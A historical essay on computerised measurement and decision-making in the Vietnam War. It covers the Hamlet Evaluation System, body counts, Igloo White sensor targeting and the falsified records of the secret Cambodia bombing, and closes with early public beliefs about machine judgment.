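For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), a report for the Army, Pool, Fowler and colleagues questioned 40 district advisers in the field, starting in August 1967. Pool's company, Simulmatics, had simulated voters for Kennedy's 1960 campaign. Of the 39 advisers who gave a figure, only 16 visited at least 80 percent of their hamlets in a month, and 13 visited fewer than 60 percent. Fewer than half had any training in Vietnamese, and 30 of the 40 named the Vietnamese district chief as a source of information. Advisers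 spent a little over 12 hours on average turning what they had learned into grades, or about 15 minutes a hamlet in a district of average size, though one graded his whole district in 45 minutes.

Advisers at province headquarters reviewed the worksheets and sent them to the American military command in Saigon. Operators there punched one card per hamlet, about 11,355 a month, and ran the cards through a Univac 1005. Cards got lost and the machine often broke down, according to Belcher. An IBM 360 later replaced the Univac.

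The command's description of the output, preserved in the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation*, covers ten monthly reports. One listed every hamlet with its location, population and grades. Another reprinted every change advisers had entered since January 1967, so it grew longer each month. Two were map overlays, one of which plotted each hamlet's letter at its location. The usual estimate for all the output is 90,000 pages a month, or about eight per hamlet. The command in Saigon also sent the data to Enthoven's systems analysis office at the Pentagon, which prepared analyses for the Joint Chiefs, the Secretary of Defense and the president.

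The computer calculated averages and totals and displayed them on paper. It did not recommend what to do about any hamlet.

### What the average hid

The computer calculated each hamlet's overall grade by converting its 18 letter grades to numbers, from 5 for an A to 1 for an E, and averaging them. An average of at least 4.5 earned an A, 3.5 a B, 2.5 a C and 1.5 a D. The command called A, B and C hamlets "relatively secure", and the share of the population living in them became the headline figure.

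A hamlet rated D on all nine security indicators and B on all nine development indicators would total 9 × 2 + 9 × 4 = 54 points, an average of 54 / 18 = 3, or a C. The command described a typical D hamlet as one where the Viet Cong were active at night and taxed and terrorized people during the month. The hamlet in this example would still count as relatively secure, because development scores for things like a school and a midwife would raise its average.

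The command's instructions gave the opposite example, a hamlet with three As, four Bs and two Cs for security but two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. Those grades also total 54, so a well-defended hamlet with hardly any services got the same C as a well-served hamlet that the Viet Cong entered at night. Even a hypothetical hamlet with nine Es for security and nine As for development would total 54.

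A careful reader could avoid the mistake, because the printouts also gave separate scores for security and development. The system combined them because an earlier reporting system had concentrated on military protection, and Pentagon analysts thought that schools and public works might be better evidence of lasting control. But "relatively secure" was a generous label even for a hamlet whose grades were all Cs. By the command's description, such a hamlet might still have snipers and mines on the routes leading to it.

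Some advisers pointed out that the worksheet had no place to record whether people were loyal to the government, even though their loyalty was the purpose of the program.

### Checking the advisers

Pool's team tested the grades by interviewing Vietnamese in 28 of the 40 districts. Students from Saigon University spoke to 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. They skipped hamlets rated E or held by the Viet Cong because going there was too dangerous, so the test left out the places where the government was weakest.

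Analysts read the interviews and graded each hamlet three times by the HES guidelines, first from the residents' answers, then from the hamlet chief's, and then by their own judgment of both. They then calculated the correlation between each set of grades and the advisers'. A correlation of 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means one does not help predict the other. The residents knew too little for the analysts to compare security and development separately.

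| Source of the comparison grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Pool and colleagues concluded that HES was "basically sound" as a reporting system for the country and its districts, and reasonably reliable for trends in security. They thought the separate indicators were too unreliable to judge a single hamlet. In the system's defense, they noted that their own comparison grades were also rough, which lowers any correlation.

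That is a fair point, but the figures support a weaker conclusion than theirs. Even a correlation of 0.53 means that one set of grades accounts for only about 28 percent of the variation in the other. The advisers' overall grades came within one letter of the residents' in 68.9 percent of the hamlets, compared with the 66.8 percent expected by chance. The chiefs agreed with the advisers best, but 18 of the 40 advisers had named village and hamlet chiefs as sources, so some of that agreement probably arose because the advisers' grades drew on the chiefs' own information. The interviews also compared hamlets at only one time, so they could not show whether the grades followed changes from month to month, as they would need to for measuring trends.

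The advisers did best on visible events. Their grades for military incidents had a correlation of 0.51 with those from the chiefs' interviews. Their grades for whether friendly troops had behaved badly toward the people of a hamlet had a correlation slightly below zero with those from each of the other sources: residents, chiefs and analysts. Advisers who knew some Vietnamese agreed with the analysts in 14 of 16 districts, while the other advisers agreed with them in 6 of 12.

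### Pressure to show progress

An adviser who reported a decline might appear to have failed. Belcher writes that pressure from superiors gave advisers an incentive to make conditions look better than they were. Pool's team looked for this in 1967 and found little of it. Officers at province headquarters denied using the ratings in the efficiency reports that affected an adviser's career. Only one adviser said he took his superior's reaction into account, and only two said a Vietnamese district chief had pressed them, unsuccessfully, to change a rating.

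The men who gave these answers had reason to deny it, though the researchers promised them anonymity. The researchers also conceded that declines might be going unreported, and warned that advisers might take more emphasis from their superiors as a call to show progress. The advisers' overall grades were already more than one letter higher than the residents' in 29 percent of the hamlets and more than one letter lower in 2 percent.

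Ratings could become more optimistic without anyone lying. Advisers in their first three months agreed with the analysts in 10 of 11 districts. Those who had served more than seven months agreed in 8 of 13, and most of the rest gave higher grades than the analysts. The longer-serving advisers may have known their districts better, or come to see the hamlets as their own work. Pool and colleagues argued correctly that a constant bias does not hide a trend. But if the bias changes, for example because headquarters starts paying more attention to the ratings, the ratings shift just as they would if the war had changed.

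The ratings mattered most to the public around the Tet offensive. In late 1967, as President Johnson's administration tried to convince Americans that the war was going well, officials cited HES to say that about 67 percent of South Vietnam's people were relatively secure. At the end of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns. Many Americans concluded that the officials had deceived them or themselves.

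HES was poorly suited to warning of an attack like this because advisers graded conditions in and around hamlets, and many of the attackers had passed through the countryside on their way to the towns. Only one of the 18 indicators dealt with outside enemy forces, so dropping it from A to E would have lowered a hamlet's average by 4/18, or about 0.2 of a grade. The damage did show up afterward, when the share of the population rated relatively secure fell to about 60 percent in February, a loss of more than a million people. By the end of the year, that share was higher than before the offensive.

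### Who used the ratings?

Pool's team also asked what officers did with the printouts. At most headquarters, a captain or major read them and took material for briefings. Three of the four corps, the American regional commands, made little use of them in managing the war. Officers complained of too much paper, maps that were too small and a scheme that was too complicated. Some disliked machine-made reports, and some did not trust the ratings. District advisers learned little from the printouts because they had supplied the information themselves.

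Belcher argues that the monthly reports and maps let advisers and commanders adjust their operations hamlet by hamlet. The designers hoped for this, but the 1967 interviews are better evidence of what happened, at least in the system's first year.

The ratings most clearly affected a decision after Tet. From November 1968 to January 1969, American and South Vietnamese officials ran the Accelerated Pacification Campaign, which aimed to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C rating. Planners used the ratings to help choose the hamlets and to define success. But the decision to launch the campaign was political, because leaders in Saigon wanted to hold as much of the countryside as possible in case peace talks led to a cease-fire.

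Using the grade as a target made it less useful as a measurement. A hamlet with a total of 43 was a D, and raising two of its individual grades by one letter was enough to make it a C. Driving out guerrillas would do this, but so would starting a public works project and a literacy class. People chose the goal and could have ignored the ratings, so in the strict sense HES decided nothing here, but they let a formula determine which hamlets counted as won.

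### Facts instead of grades

The field study had shown that advisers did not all grade by the same standard. Enthoven's old office responded with a revised system, HES 70, which began collecting data in July 1969 and replaced the original in 1970. Instead of giving grades, advisers now answered multiple-choice questions of fact, 21 a month about each hamlet and 4 about its village, with another 143 every quarter. They reported, for example, whether armed enemy forces had been present in inhabited parts of the hamlet during the month, and if so, whether once, sporadically or regularly, and whether the enemy collected taxes from households. They also recorded whether the Vietnamese district chief agreed with their answers, and if not, whether the chief was more optimistic or more pessimistic.

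A program turned the advisers' answers into grades using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose a hamlet is equally likely to be secure or insecure, and experts judge that advisers would report no armed enemy in 80 percent of secure hamlets and 20 percent of insecure ones. That report is four times as likely for a secure hamlet, so when an adviser makes it, the odds that the hamlet is secure rise from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. The real program chose among several grades, not just two. It scored 19 aspects of pacification, from enemy military presence to land ownership, and then combined the scores.

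The same answers now produced the same grade everywhere, which the old system could not ensure. But experts, rather than advisers, now judged how much each answer meant. If the experts had thought the answer only twice as likely in a secure hamlet, the same report would have produced 67 percent. Advisers also found it harder to predict what grade their answers would produce, which made the system harder to cheat but also made wrong grades harder for them to spot.

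In January 1971 the Pentagon changed the scoring again to give more weight to political factors, such as terrorism and the Viet Cong's secret organization. The Vietnam Special Studies Group, which assessed the war for the Nixon White House, set the overall grades aside. According to NARA, it used ten answers for each hamlet to sort the hamlets into categories such as government control, Viet Cong control and influence by both sides. Some signs of Viet Cong activity could veto a finding of government control, and under such a rule, having a school could not offset guerrilla activity at night.

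By the early 1970s, HES had rated more than 90 percent of the population as relatively secure. After the American advisers withdrew in 1972, Vietnamese officials filled out the forms, so the South Vietnamese government was rating its own performance. The last data are from January 1974. In 1975, North Vietnam conquered the South with tanks and regular divisions, a threat that the hamlet questionnaires could not measure.

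### The body count

The count of enemy dead was a cruder measure, but it mattered more to General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until mid-1968. His strategy was attrition. He hoped to reach the "crossover point", at which North Vietnam and the Viet Cong would lose men faster than they could replace them.

After a fight, soldiers counted the enemy bodies they found, and their officer radioed the number to his battalion. Headquarters at each level added up the reports and passed them to Saigon, where computers helped store and total them. Soldiers often could not search the ground safely, and the enemy carried away many of its dead, so officers added estimates based on blood trails or on what artillery and aircraft had probably killed.

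Many errors in the body count pushed the total up. Commanders judged units by their counts, two units could claim the same bodies, and soldiers often reported dead civilians as Viet Cong. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61 percent said the count was often inflated. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Some of the dead may have been unarmed porters, and surviving fighters may have carried off weapons, but many of the dead were probably civilians.

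Westmoreland cared about whether the enemy force was shrinking, and a moderate exaggeration of its losses could reverse the answer. In an invented example, the enemy can replace 14,000 men a month and the Americans report 15,000 losses, so the force appears to shrink by 1,000 a month. If the reports are 30 percent too high, the true losses are about 11,500, and the force is growing by about 2,500 a month.

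In April 1967 Westmoreland told Johnson that his forces seemed to have reached the crossover point, where enemy losses exceeded replacements, everywhere except in the two northernmost provinces. Enthoven's office disagreed with the whole strategy because its analysts found that the enemy started most of the fights and could break them off, and so could keep its losses at a level it could sustain however many troops the Americans sent. Westmoreland had asked for as many as 200,000 more men. Johnson approved roughly a quarter of them that summer, so the body count did not dictate his decision.

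The body count had more influence on the officers and soldiers who did the counting, since a unit that wanted a high number had a reason to shoot when unsure. Belcher notes that the killing did not turn villagers into supporters of the Saigon government. HES 70 included a partial check on this, a monthly question about whether friendly military action had killed any civilians in the hamlet, and whether it had killed more than five.

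### What the data are good for

Thomas Thayer, who had directed much of the Pentagon's statistical work on Vietnam, defended the data in *War Without Fronts* (1985). He thought that individual figures were often poor but that large numbers of them could still reveal patterns no single officer could see. This defense is sensible if the errors are random, because they then tend to cancel out in large totals. But the errors in the body count mostly ran in one direction, so adding up more reports did not remove them.

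In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used HES data to test Kalyvas's theory of killing in civil wars. The theory starts from the fact that an armed group needs informers to pick out individual enemies. People do not dare to inform where the group has no control, and few enemies are left to kill where it has full control. Selective killing should therefore be most common where a group has most of the control but not all of it. HES 70 suited this test because it asked separately about attacks on particular people, such as kidnappings and assassinations, and about indiscriminate terror, such as mines and bombings. Kalyvas and Kocher found that the Viet Cong's selective violence broadly followed the predicted pattern.

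The answers suited the researchers' purpose better than the original one. The Pentagon had wanted to know whether it was winning, which depended on weights that nobody could check. The researchers only needed to know where certain events had happened, and the 1967 study had found that advisers reported events most reliably. Researchers also have to avoid comparing attacks with a hamlet's overall grade, because the grade already partly reflected those attacks.

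Advisers also knew least about the most dangerous places. Among the advisers whom Pool and colleagues interviewed, 7 of the 11 who considered their districts insecure visited fewer than 60 percent of their hamlets in a month, compared with 3 of the 14 who considered them very secure. An assassination in a hamlet that no adviser could reach was less likely to get into the data, so some of the apparent calm in places under firm Viet Cong control may reflect missing reports. Belcher objects more broadly that reducing village life to stored data is a form of "epistemic violence", and would presumably say the same of accurate data. But for many hamlets these files are the only regular record of who was attacked there, and the Americans' own side carried out some of the recorded attacks.

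## Did computers choose bombing targets in Vietnam and Cambodia?

The hamlet ratings described conditions over a whole month. In neighboring Laos, American computers processed signals from trucks still on the road, and aircraft sometimes bombed the trucks minutes later. "We wire the Ho Chi Minh Trail like a drugstore pinball machine," an Air Force officer told a journalist in 1971. The Air Force's system, called Igloo White, monitored the network of roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South.

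By 1966 McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), 47 university scientists in a summer study proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors as an alternative. The Joint Chiefs and the senior commanders in the Pacific opposed the idea, but McNamara went ahead. The sensors on the truck routes began operating on December 1, 1967.

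### From a vibration to a printout

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of four to eight along a road. Some carried microphones and hung in the trees from parachutes, while others stuck in the ground and detected vibrations. Their signals were weak, so aircraft circling overhead relayed them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where an Air Force unit, Task Force Alpha, ran the computers.

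Colonel Jesse Gatlin watched the center at work in March 1968 for an Air Force history, *Igloo White (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968). He reported that the computer printed a new sheet every five minutes for each of four target assessment officers, most of them lieutenants. The sheet showed what percentage of each minute each sensor had been active over the previous 50 minutes.

Thunder, gunfire, animals and faulty sensors also put numbers on the sheet, so the officer looked for sensors that had gone off one after another at a speed trucks could travel. A blank column could mean an empty road or a dead sensor, and of the 886 sensors that aircraft had dropped on the truck routes by March 23, only 177 still worked. If two sensors were 850 meters apart (an invented distance) and the second started three minutes after the first, the trucks were covering about 283 meters a minute, or 17 kilometers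 an hour. The officer estimated the number of trucks from how long each sensor stayed active. In Gatlin's example, the officer reported five trucks heading north at 17 kilometers an hour.

The speed estimate was rougher than it looked because the sheet was divided into minutes. A three-minute gap could be anything between two and four minutes, so the speed could be anywhere from 13 to 25 kilometers an hour. Trucks ten kilometers from a good place to attack them might take anywhere from 24 to 47 minutes to get there. Readings from more sensors along the road narrowed the range.

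The computer collected and displayed the signals, and a lieutenant judged whether they came from trucks.

### Who could refuse a strike?

In early 1968, an attack needed the agreement of people at several points.

| Step | Who could stop it | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a string of sensors | The US ambassador in Laos | The location, and several days to consider it |
| Reporting a target | The target assessment officer | The printout, and experience of those sensors |
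| Sending an aircraft to look | Controllers in an airborne command post | The report, the weather and other targets |
| Attacking | The forward air controller and the strike pilots | Whatever they could see |

The ambassador's approval mattered because enemy, friendly and civilian trucks on the same road would have produced the same sensor readings. An American spokesman told a Bangkok newspaper that the sensors were in areas without friendly troops, so that they would not cause air raids on Laotian soldiers.

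Task Force Alpha could only recommend targets, and the controllers in the airborne command post usually had better ones. In January 1968 they received more than 1,200 reports, of which 1,114 remained unverified. In 374 of these cases, the forward air controller, a pilot who searched for targets and directed strikes onto them, saw nothing. In 328, other strikes were already in progress. Bad weather accounted for 155 and a lack of forward air controllers for 138. From December 1 to March 24, Task Force Alpha reported 3,964 targets. Pilots confirmed 446 and attacked 370, about 9 percent of those reported.

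Refusals on this scale also affected the lieutenants, who seldom learned whether a report had been right. Gatlin found that not knowing made them less confident and less willing to declare targets.

Official summaries disagree about who gave the orders. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Construction of the Infiltration Surveillance Center Begins* says the center's analysts assigned air strikes, while the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* says commanders elsewhere sent the aircraft. The museum's version fits most of the period, but the analysts' role did grow for a time. Caine's report, also titled *Igloo White* (1970), says Task Force Alpha directed strike aircraft itself from October 1968 to April 1969. The Air Force then returned control to the airborne command post. Project CHECO, the Air Force history program for which Caine wrote, estimated that the center passed on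 only about 4 percent of the truck movements it processed in the following dry season. The controllers could not have handled them all.

### Bombing a prediction

The computer had the most influence in Commando Bolt, an operation that began in November 1969. An experienced fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at screens in the control room at Nakhon Phanom. When sensors became active, the officers compared the signals with those from other sensors and could have a technician listen through a microphone. If they judged that the signals came from real trucks, they switched to a map on which a symbol, the "worm", moved along the road at the trucks' calculated speed. The computer also displayed when the trucks would reach each of several preset strike points.

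The officers might then call for bombs on one of these points at 36 minutes past the hour. Fighters found the point by radio navigation, often in cloud or darkness, and usually dropped cluster bombs over about 3,000 feet of road. A truck traveling at 17 kilometers an hour would cross that stretch in a little over three minutes. If the bombs were centered on the predicted position, the truck would be outside the stretch when the prediction was off by more than about a minute and a half.

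The two officers had the authority and enough time to refuse, so by the strict definition they made the decision. However, almost everything they knew came from the sensors. The pilots could turn back because of antiaircraft fire or a fault in the airplane, but many could not see whether there was a truck below. They had less chance to correct an error than the fighter pilots in SAGE, whose own radar had to find the bomber.

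They often could not see the results either. By mid-January 1970, nobody had observed the outcome of 64 percent of the fast jets' attacks. After 23 attacks on the night of January 11, crews reported four fires and one silenced gun. Photographs later showed 19 destroyed trucks, but nothing proved that these attacks had hit them.

### Deceiving the sensors

The North Vietnamese knew about the sensors. They destroyed some, drove animals along the trail, and hung buckets of urine in the trees. The urine was presumably meant to fool the "people sniffer", a chemical detector, and could not have affected the vibration sensors. Animals could have set those off, but a herd walks much more slowly than a truck normally drives, so an attentive officer might have rejected the pattern. The Air Force never established how many bombs fell on decoys.

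Prisoners and defectors told interrogators that soldiers on the trail had orders to whisper and to cut firewood instead of breaking it. These precautions guarded against microphones, but the most common sensors detected vibration. Trucks could avoid detection more effectively by taking another road. In 1971 sensors covered only about 3.5 percent of the Laotian roads that trucks could use, and the North Vietnamese were building a mile or two of new road a day. In 1972 their tanks came down the whole trail without the system detecting them.

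Caine describes periods in 1968 when few signals reached the center. Engineers traced the losses to American aircraft that were jamming enemy radar during B-52 raids.

### How many trucks?

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, reported the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged on the trail in each dry season, when most of the traffic moved. Staff of a Senate subcommittee wrote in 1971 that most officials discounted such claims by about 30 percent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) discounted them by 75 percent. The table applies both discounts to all three seasons.

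| Dry season | Air Force claim | Less 30% | Less 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–69 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 1,500 |
| 1969–70 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 1970–71 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 |

The Senate staff also pointed out that the latest total was larger than the number of trucks the American embassy believed North Vietnam had. The Air Force's own figures raise a similar problem. Caine put the number of trucks in Laos at about 1,300 and the number destroyed or damaged in December 1968 at 27 a day. At that rate, the whole fleet would have been hit within 48 days. By April the rate was 44 a day, enough to hit the whole fleet in 30 days. The CIA examined a similar prediction, that the trail's trucks would be gone by the end of the year, after pilots reported 531 destroyed and 198 damaged in November. But the trucks kept coming, so North Vietnam must have been replacing and repairing them quickly,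 and the claims were probably too high as well. A damaged truck could also return to the road and be counted again.

The intelligence discount was not measured either, and Air & Space Forces Magazine calls it arbitrary. The magazine cites the Air Force historian Eduard Mark, who found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. Mark thought this made the claims reasonable to discuss but did not prove them. In *CIA Memorandum on North Vietnamese Trucks*, a White House summary of the agency's findings, Negroponte accepted that kills had more than doubled from 1970 to 1971 and reported that Hanoi was importing many more trucks as a result.

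Even a correct count of trucks would not have shown how much cargo reached the South. The CIA and DIA disagreed about this too. *Logistics and Force Diversion/Destruction Evidence on South Laos*, a memorandum on the dispute, suggested that both could be right if the CIA meant supplies entering Laos and the DIA meant supplies leaving it at the other end.

The computers contributed little to the increase in truck kills. Negroponte credited much of it to the AC-130 gunship, a transport airplane with side-firing guns and its own night sensors, which mostly found its own targets. Caine estimated that Igloo White had contributed information to about a quarter of the trucks destroyed or damaged in the 1968–69 campaign. That would be roughly 1,500 of the 6,000 claimed, if the claimed total is accurate.

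### Two sets of coordinates

Computers had a different role in Operation Menu, the secret bombing of Cambodia. From March 1969 to May 1970, B-52s flew 3,875 sorties against North Vietnamese and Viet Cong bases in the neutral country. President Nixon approved the bombing, and the American command in Saigon proposed the targets.

For each raid, the command submitted one strike request through normal channels for a target in South Vietnam near the border, and another through a secret channel for the real target in Cambodia. Briefers told the bomber crews about the South Vietnamese target, but also told the pilots and navigators to follow a ground radar station's instructions on when to release the bombs.

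In 1970 Major Hal Knight supervised a crew at one of these stations, at Bien Hoa near Saigon. A courier brought him the Cambodian coordinates before a raid. His crew used a desktop computer to work out the settings for guiding the bombers to those coordinates, then directed the planes there by radar. Afterward Knight burned the paperwork and reported that the bombs had fallen on the South Vietnamese target. Pentagon staff later used computerized records built from such reports.

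The computers had worked properly throughout. The false record was hard to detect because only the location was wrong. The number of aircraft, the fuel and the bombs were real, so the bombs recorded as dropped would have matched those taken from storage. The false location resembled NORAD's false numbers of 1980, which went out with valid checks attached, except that people had entered it deliberately.

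Knight had objected at the time. He recalled that when he asked whom they were hiding the raids from, an officer guessed that it was the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. After leaving the Air Force, he wrote to Senator William Proxmire in early 1973, and his letter reached the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon had sent that committee bombing statistics that showed no B-52 raids on Cambodia before May 1970.

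The hearings began on July 16. According to RallyPoint's *Senate begins investigations into secret bombing of Cambodia*, the Pentagon acknowledged that Nixon and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had authorized the raids. Laird and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, denied knowing that anyone had falsified the records. Prince Norodom Sihanouk, who had ruled Cambodia at the time, denied the State Department's claim that he had requested or authorized the bombing.

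Pentagon officials argued that accurate reports had gone through the secret channel to everyone who needed them, and that the staff who compiled the Senate's figures had not known about the raids. The second point is plausible, and the deception worked through honest clerks who passed on false figures from an official file. But the first point is right only if Congress did not need to know. Congress could have refused to pay for the bombing, and the false records took away its chance to do so.

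### "Slaves to these damned computers"

Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1973, supposedly explained the affair by saying that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers". The remark is famous mostly because the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum quoted it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) as a warning about trust in machines. He apparently took it from newspaper coverage of the hearings. Readers can check the wording, and the question Moorer was answering, in the printed record, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973). Without that context, the quotation is weak evidence of what he meant. Moorer became chairman in July 1970, after Menu had ended, but he had sat on the Joint Chiefs as head of the Navy during it.

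He may have meant that the reporting system required an entry for every flight, to account for fuel and bombs. That would explain why someone had to enter a location, but not why the location had to be false, since the Air Force could have kept a true entry secret. If he meant that officials had trusted the printouts they sent to Congress, he was describing a real mistake, but one that people had caused.

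Igloo White gives more support than the Cambodia raids to the idea that a computer could direct a bombing campaign. People chose the road, the strike points and the rules for attacking, but a wrong prediction could send bombs onto an empty road. A forward air controller who found no trucks could correct that error on the spot. In Cambodia, the bombs went where people had chosen, but the computerized records misled those who checked afterward. Correcting the records required the original coordinates. Knight had burned his, so the Senate had to rely on his memory until the Pentagon admitted the raids.

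## How did these stories shape beliefs about machine judgment?

By 1973, when Admiral Moorer supposedly called the military "slaves to these damned computers", the public had been reading about machines that might take over decisions for a quarter of a century. The stories may have created the belief that this could happen, but headlines show only what editors chose to print, and surveys show only what people thought when asked. Showing that a story changed anyone's mind requires more evidence, such as answers from the same people before and after they heard it, or a record of what somebody did because of it.

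### Dubarle's governing machine

On December 28, 1948, the Paris newspaper Le Monde reviewed *Cybernetics*, MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener's new book on control and communication in animals and machines. The reviewer, Dominique Dubarle, was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. He imagined that computers might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that hardly any true computers existed at the time, and certainly none in France.

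Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the whole review. Dubarle started from machines that existed or seemed close, such as antiaircraft equipment that predicted where a pilot under fire would probably fly, and a machine that could choose good chess moves. He then treated government as a game with many players and incomplete rules. He wrote that a machine could collect figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out the likely results of each policy. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every field and could, without using force, leave everyone else to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan.

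Dubarle doubted that this would happen soon. The machine would need an enormous amount of data, and he thought forecasts about people were unstable because people change their behavior when they see the results. He cited the Gallup poll, which had just wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the presidential election. He thought such forecasts would hold only if most people understood too little to react, while better-informed players exploited them, or if most people agreed to leave the decisions to a privileged few. He thought the result would be worse than hell for anyone who saw it clearly.

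Wiener quoted the review at length and answered it in the revised edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1954). He feared that some people would use such machines to control the rest, or that politicians would govern by methods as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. He was not afraid that the machine would take control by itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect". He thought both sides in the Cold War already had a governing machine of this kind, a "mechanistic technique" for making policy, and that the people who used it had become machine-like themselves. Wiener did not name an agency or describe a decision reached this way, so this was an opinion, though a well-informed one.

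By September 1950 Dubarle had become much calmer. According to Triclot, he wrote in an issue of the French journal Esprit that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue the editor, Albert Béguin, drew on Dubarle's 1948 review to warn of an inhuman city run by calculation. The review clearly influenced Béguin, but he repeated its alarm without its doubts. Seventy years later, Pièces et main d'œuvre did much the same when they presented the review as an early sign of the electronic passes that people had to show during the pandemic.

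### A machine that plays to win

Wiener based his more specific warning on chess programs that would look a couple of moves ahead, score each resulting position, and choose the move that led to the best one. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had suggested that such a program might be a first step toward a machine that evaluated military situations. Wiener took this seriously and worried about what the score would leave out. He compared a machine that makes decisions but cannot learn to the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for two hundred pounds and gets it as compensation for his son's death at a factory.

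*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) discusses a 1960 article in *Science* in which Wiener imagined a game-playing machine that controlled the button in a "push-button" nuclear war. Following the rules of its game, the machine would probably do anything to win a nominal victory, even if humanity did not survive.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a program counts a war as won when the enemy has no missiles left and its own side has at least one. One plan leaves its own side with 20 missiles and the enemy with none, but kills 100 million people at home. Another leaves everybody alive and both sides fully armed. The program chooses the first plan because it scores that outcome as a win and peace as a draw. It would make the same choice if ten times as many people died, because the score doesn't include deaths.

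The generals who rejected Edwin Paxson's turboprop bomber had noticed a similar omission in his study, which gave no value to the crews' lives. They had plenty of time to notice it, but Wiener worried about a machine so fast that people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In 1960 no such machine controlled American missiles, although SAGE's designers had considered letting the computer launch BOMARC missiles.

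Some readers thought something like Wiener's machine already existed. In *Der Mensch und die kybernetische Maschine*, a German essay of about 1963 that quotes Wiener, Baranowsky described an electronic brain that ran all American air surveillance. According to the essay, the machine weighed the military risk when radar reported attackers, and in the worst case it automatically put the nuclear defenses on alert and informed the president. This was wrong about SAGE, where officers identified the hostile aircraft and ordered the response. The false missile alarm of 1960 had not led to any known order to the forces either.

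Baranowsky made a better point when he distinguished the formal decision about war and peace, which he thought people still held, from the actual decision, which he thought had passed to the machine. A person who has authority but no real chance to refuse holds only the formal decision.

### The forecast the operators didn't believe

People who worked with computers were sometimes less impressed by them than essayists were. On November 4, 1952, CBS used a UNIVAC to forecast the presidential election on television. Ghosts of DC recounts that at 8:30 p.m., with 3,398,745 votes counted, about one-eighteenth of the final total, the computer predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would win in a landslide with 438 electoral votes. The odds in his favor were too high for the machine to express properly. Many reliable surveys had called the race uncertain, so the operators did not believe the result and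 softened the figures before the broadcast. Eisenhower won 442 electoral votes.

The operators had the authority and time to reject the computer's output, and they did. They compared it with a second source, as officers at SAC and the Pentagon did during the false alarm of 1979. The second source was right in 1979 but less accurate than the computer in the 1952 election. The operators' caution in 1952 was still reasonable, because nobody had much experience with such forecasts and early returns can come mostly from places that favor one party. The pollsters had their own reason to call the race uncertain after embarrassing themselves in 1948.

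Viewers may have learned a different lesson from election night in 1952. Ghosts of DC sums up the night as UNIVAC being right and the humans being wrong, and telling the story that way encourages people to defer to the machine next time. CBS used UNIVAC again for the 1954 elections, but that mainly shows that a computer made good television. Nobody seems to have asked the 1952 audience whether they trusted computers more afterward.

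### Headlines and surveys

The computer scientist Dianne Martin made the best-known argument that the press created the public's idea of computers. In *ENIAC* (1995), which adapts part of her earlier study of press coverage and belief, she examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She sorted the words in the headlines into names for the machine, qualities attributed to it and descriptions of what it did. The recurring names included "brain" and "robot", and the recurring qualities were speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness.

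The reporters had seen an impressive demonstration in which ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second and calculated the 30-second flight of a shell in 20 seconds. Some scientists tried to correct the description of the machine as a brain. After The Times of London called ENIAC "An Electronic Brain", the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested it, wrote to the newspaper to object. The Times printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading, but the British press kept using it.

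Martin concludes that such headlines were a major factor in how the public saw computers for decades. She documented what newspapers printed but did not study their readers. She assumed from earlier research that headlines form opinion, and some of the research she cites describes the press as a contributing cause of attitudes rather than the primary one. Her clippings also came from the files of a lawsuit over computer patents, so they may not be typical. The idea spread beyond the daily papers. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore found a myth of the thinking machine in Scientific American and New Scientist, which many scientists and engineers read.

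The main early evidence of public attitudes is a national survey that Robert Lee carried out in 1963 and published in 1970. He asked people how far they agreed with a series of statements and found two attitudes. One treated the computer as a beneficial tool, and the other treated it as an awesome thinking machine that was to some degree independent of people. The two attitudes were statistically independent, so whether someone thought computers were useful did not help predict whether that person thought computers could think. Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, describes Lee's respondents as holding either one view or the other, which obscures this result. If stories about electronic brains had mainly turned people against computers, the people most in awe of them should have been less likely to consider them useful.

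Morrison's own survey of students at an Australian university found more worry. Answers varied most on fears that computers would put people out of work, dehumanize them and control their lives. The greater worry may reflect twenty years of experience, but the different country, the student sample or different questions could also explain it.

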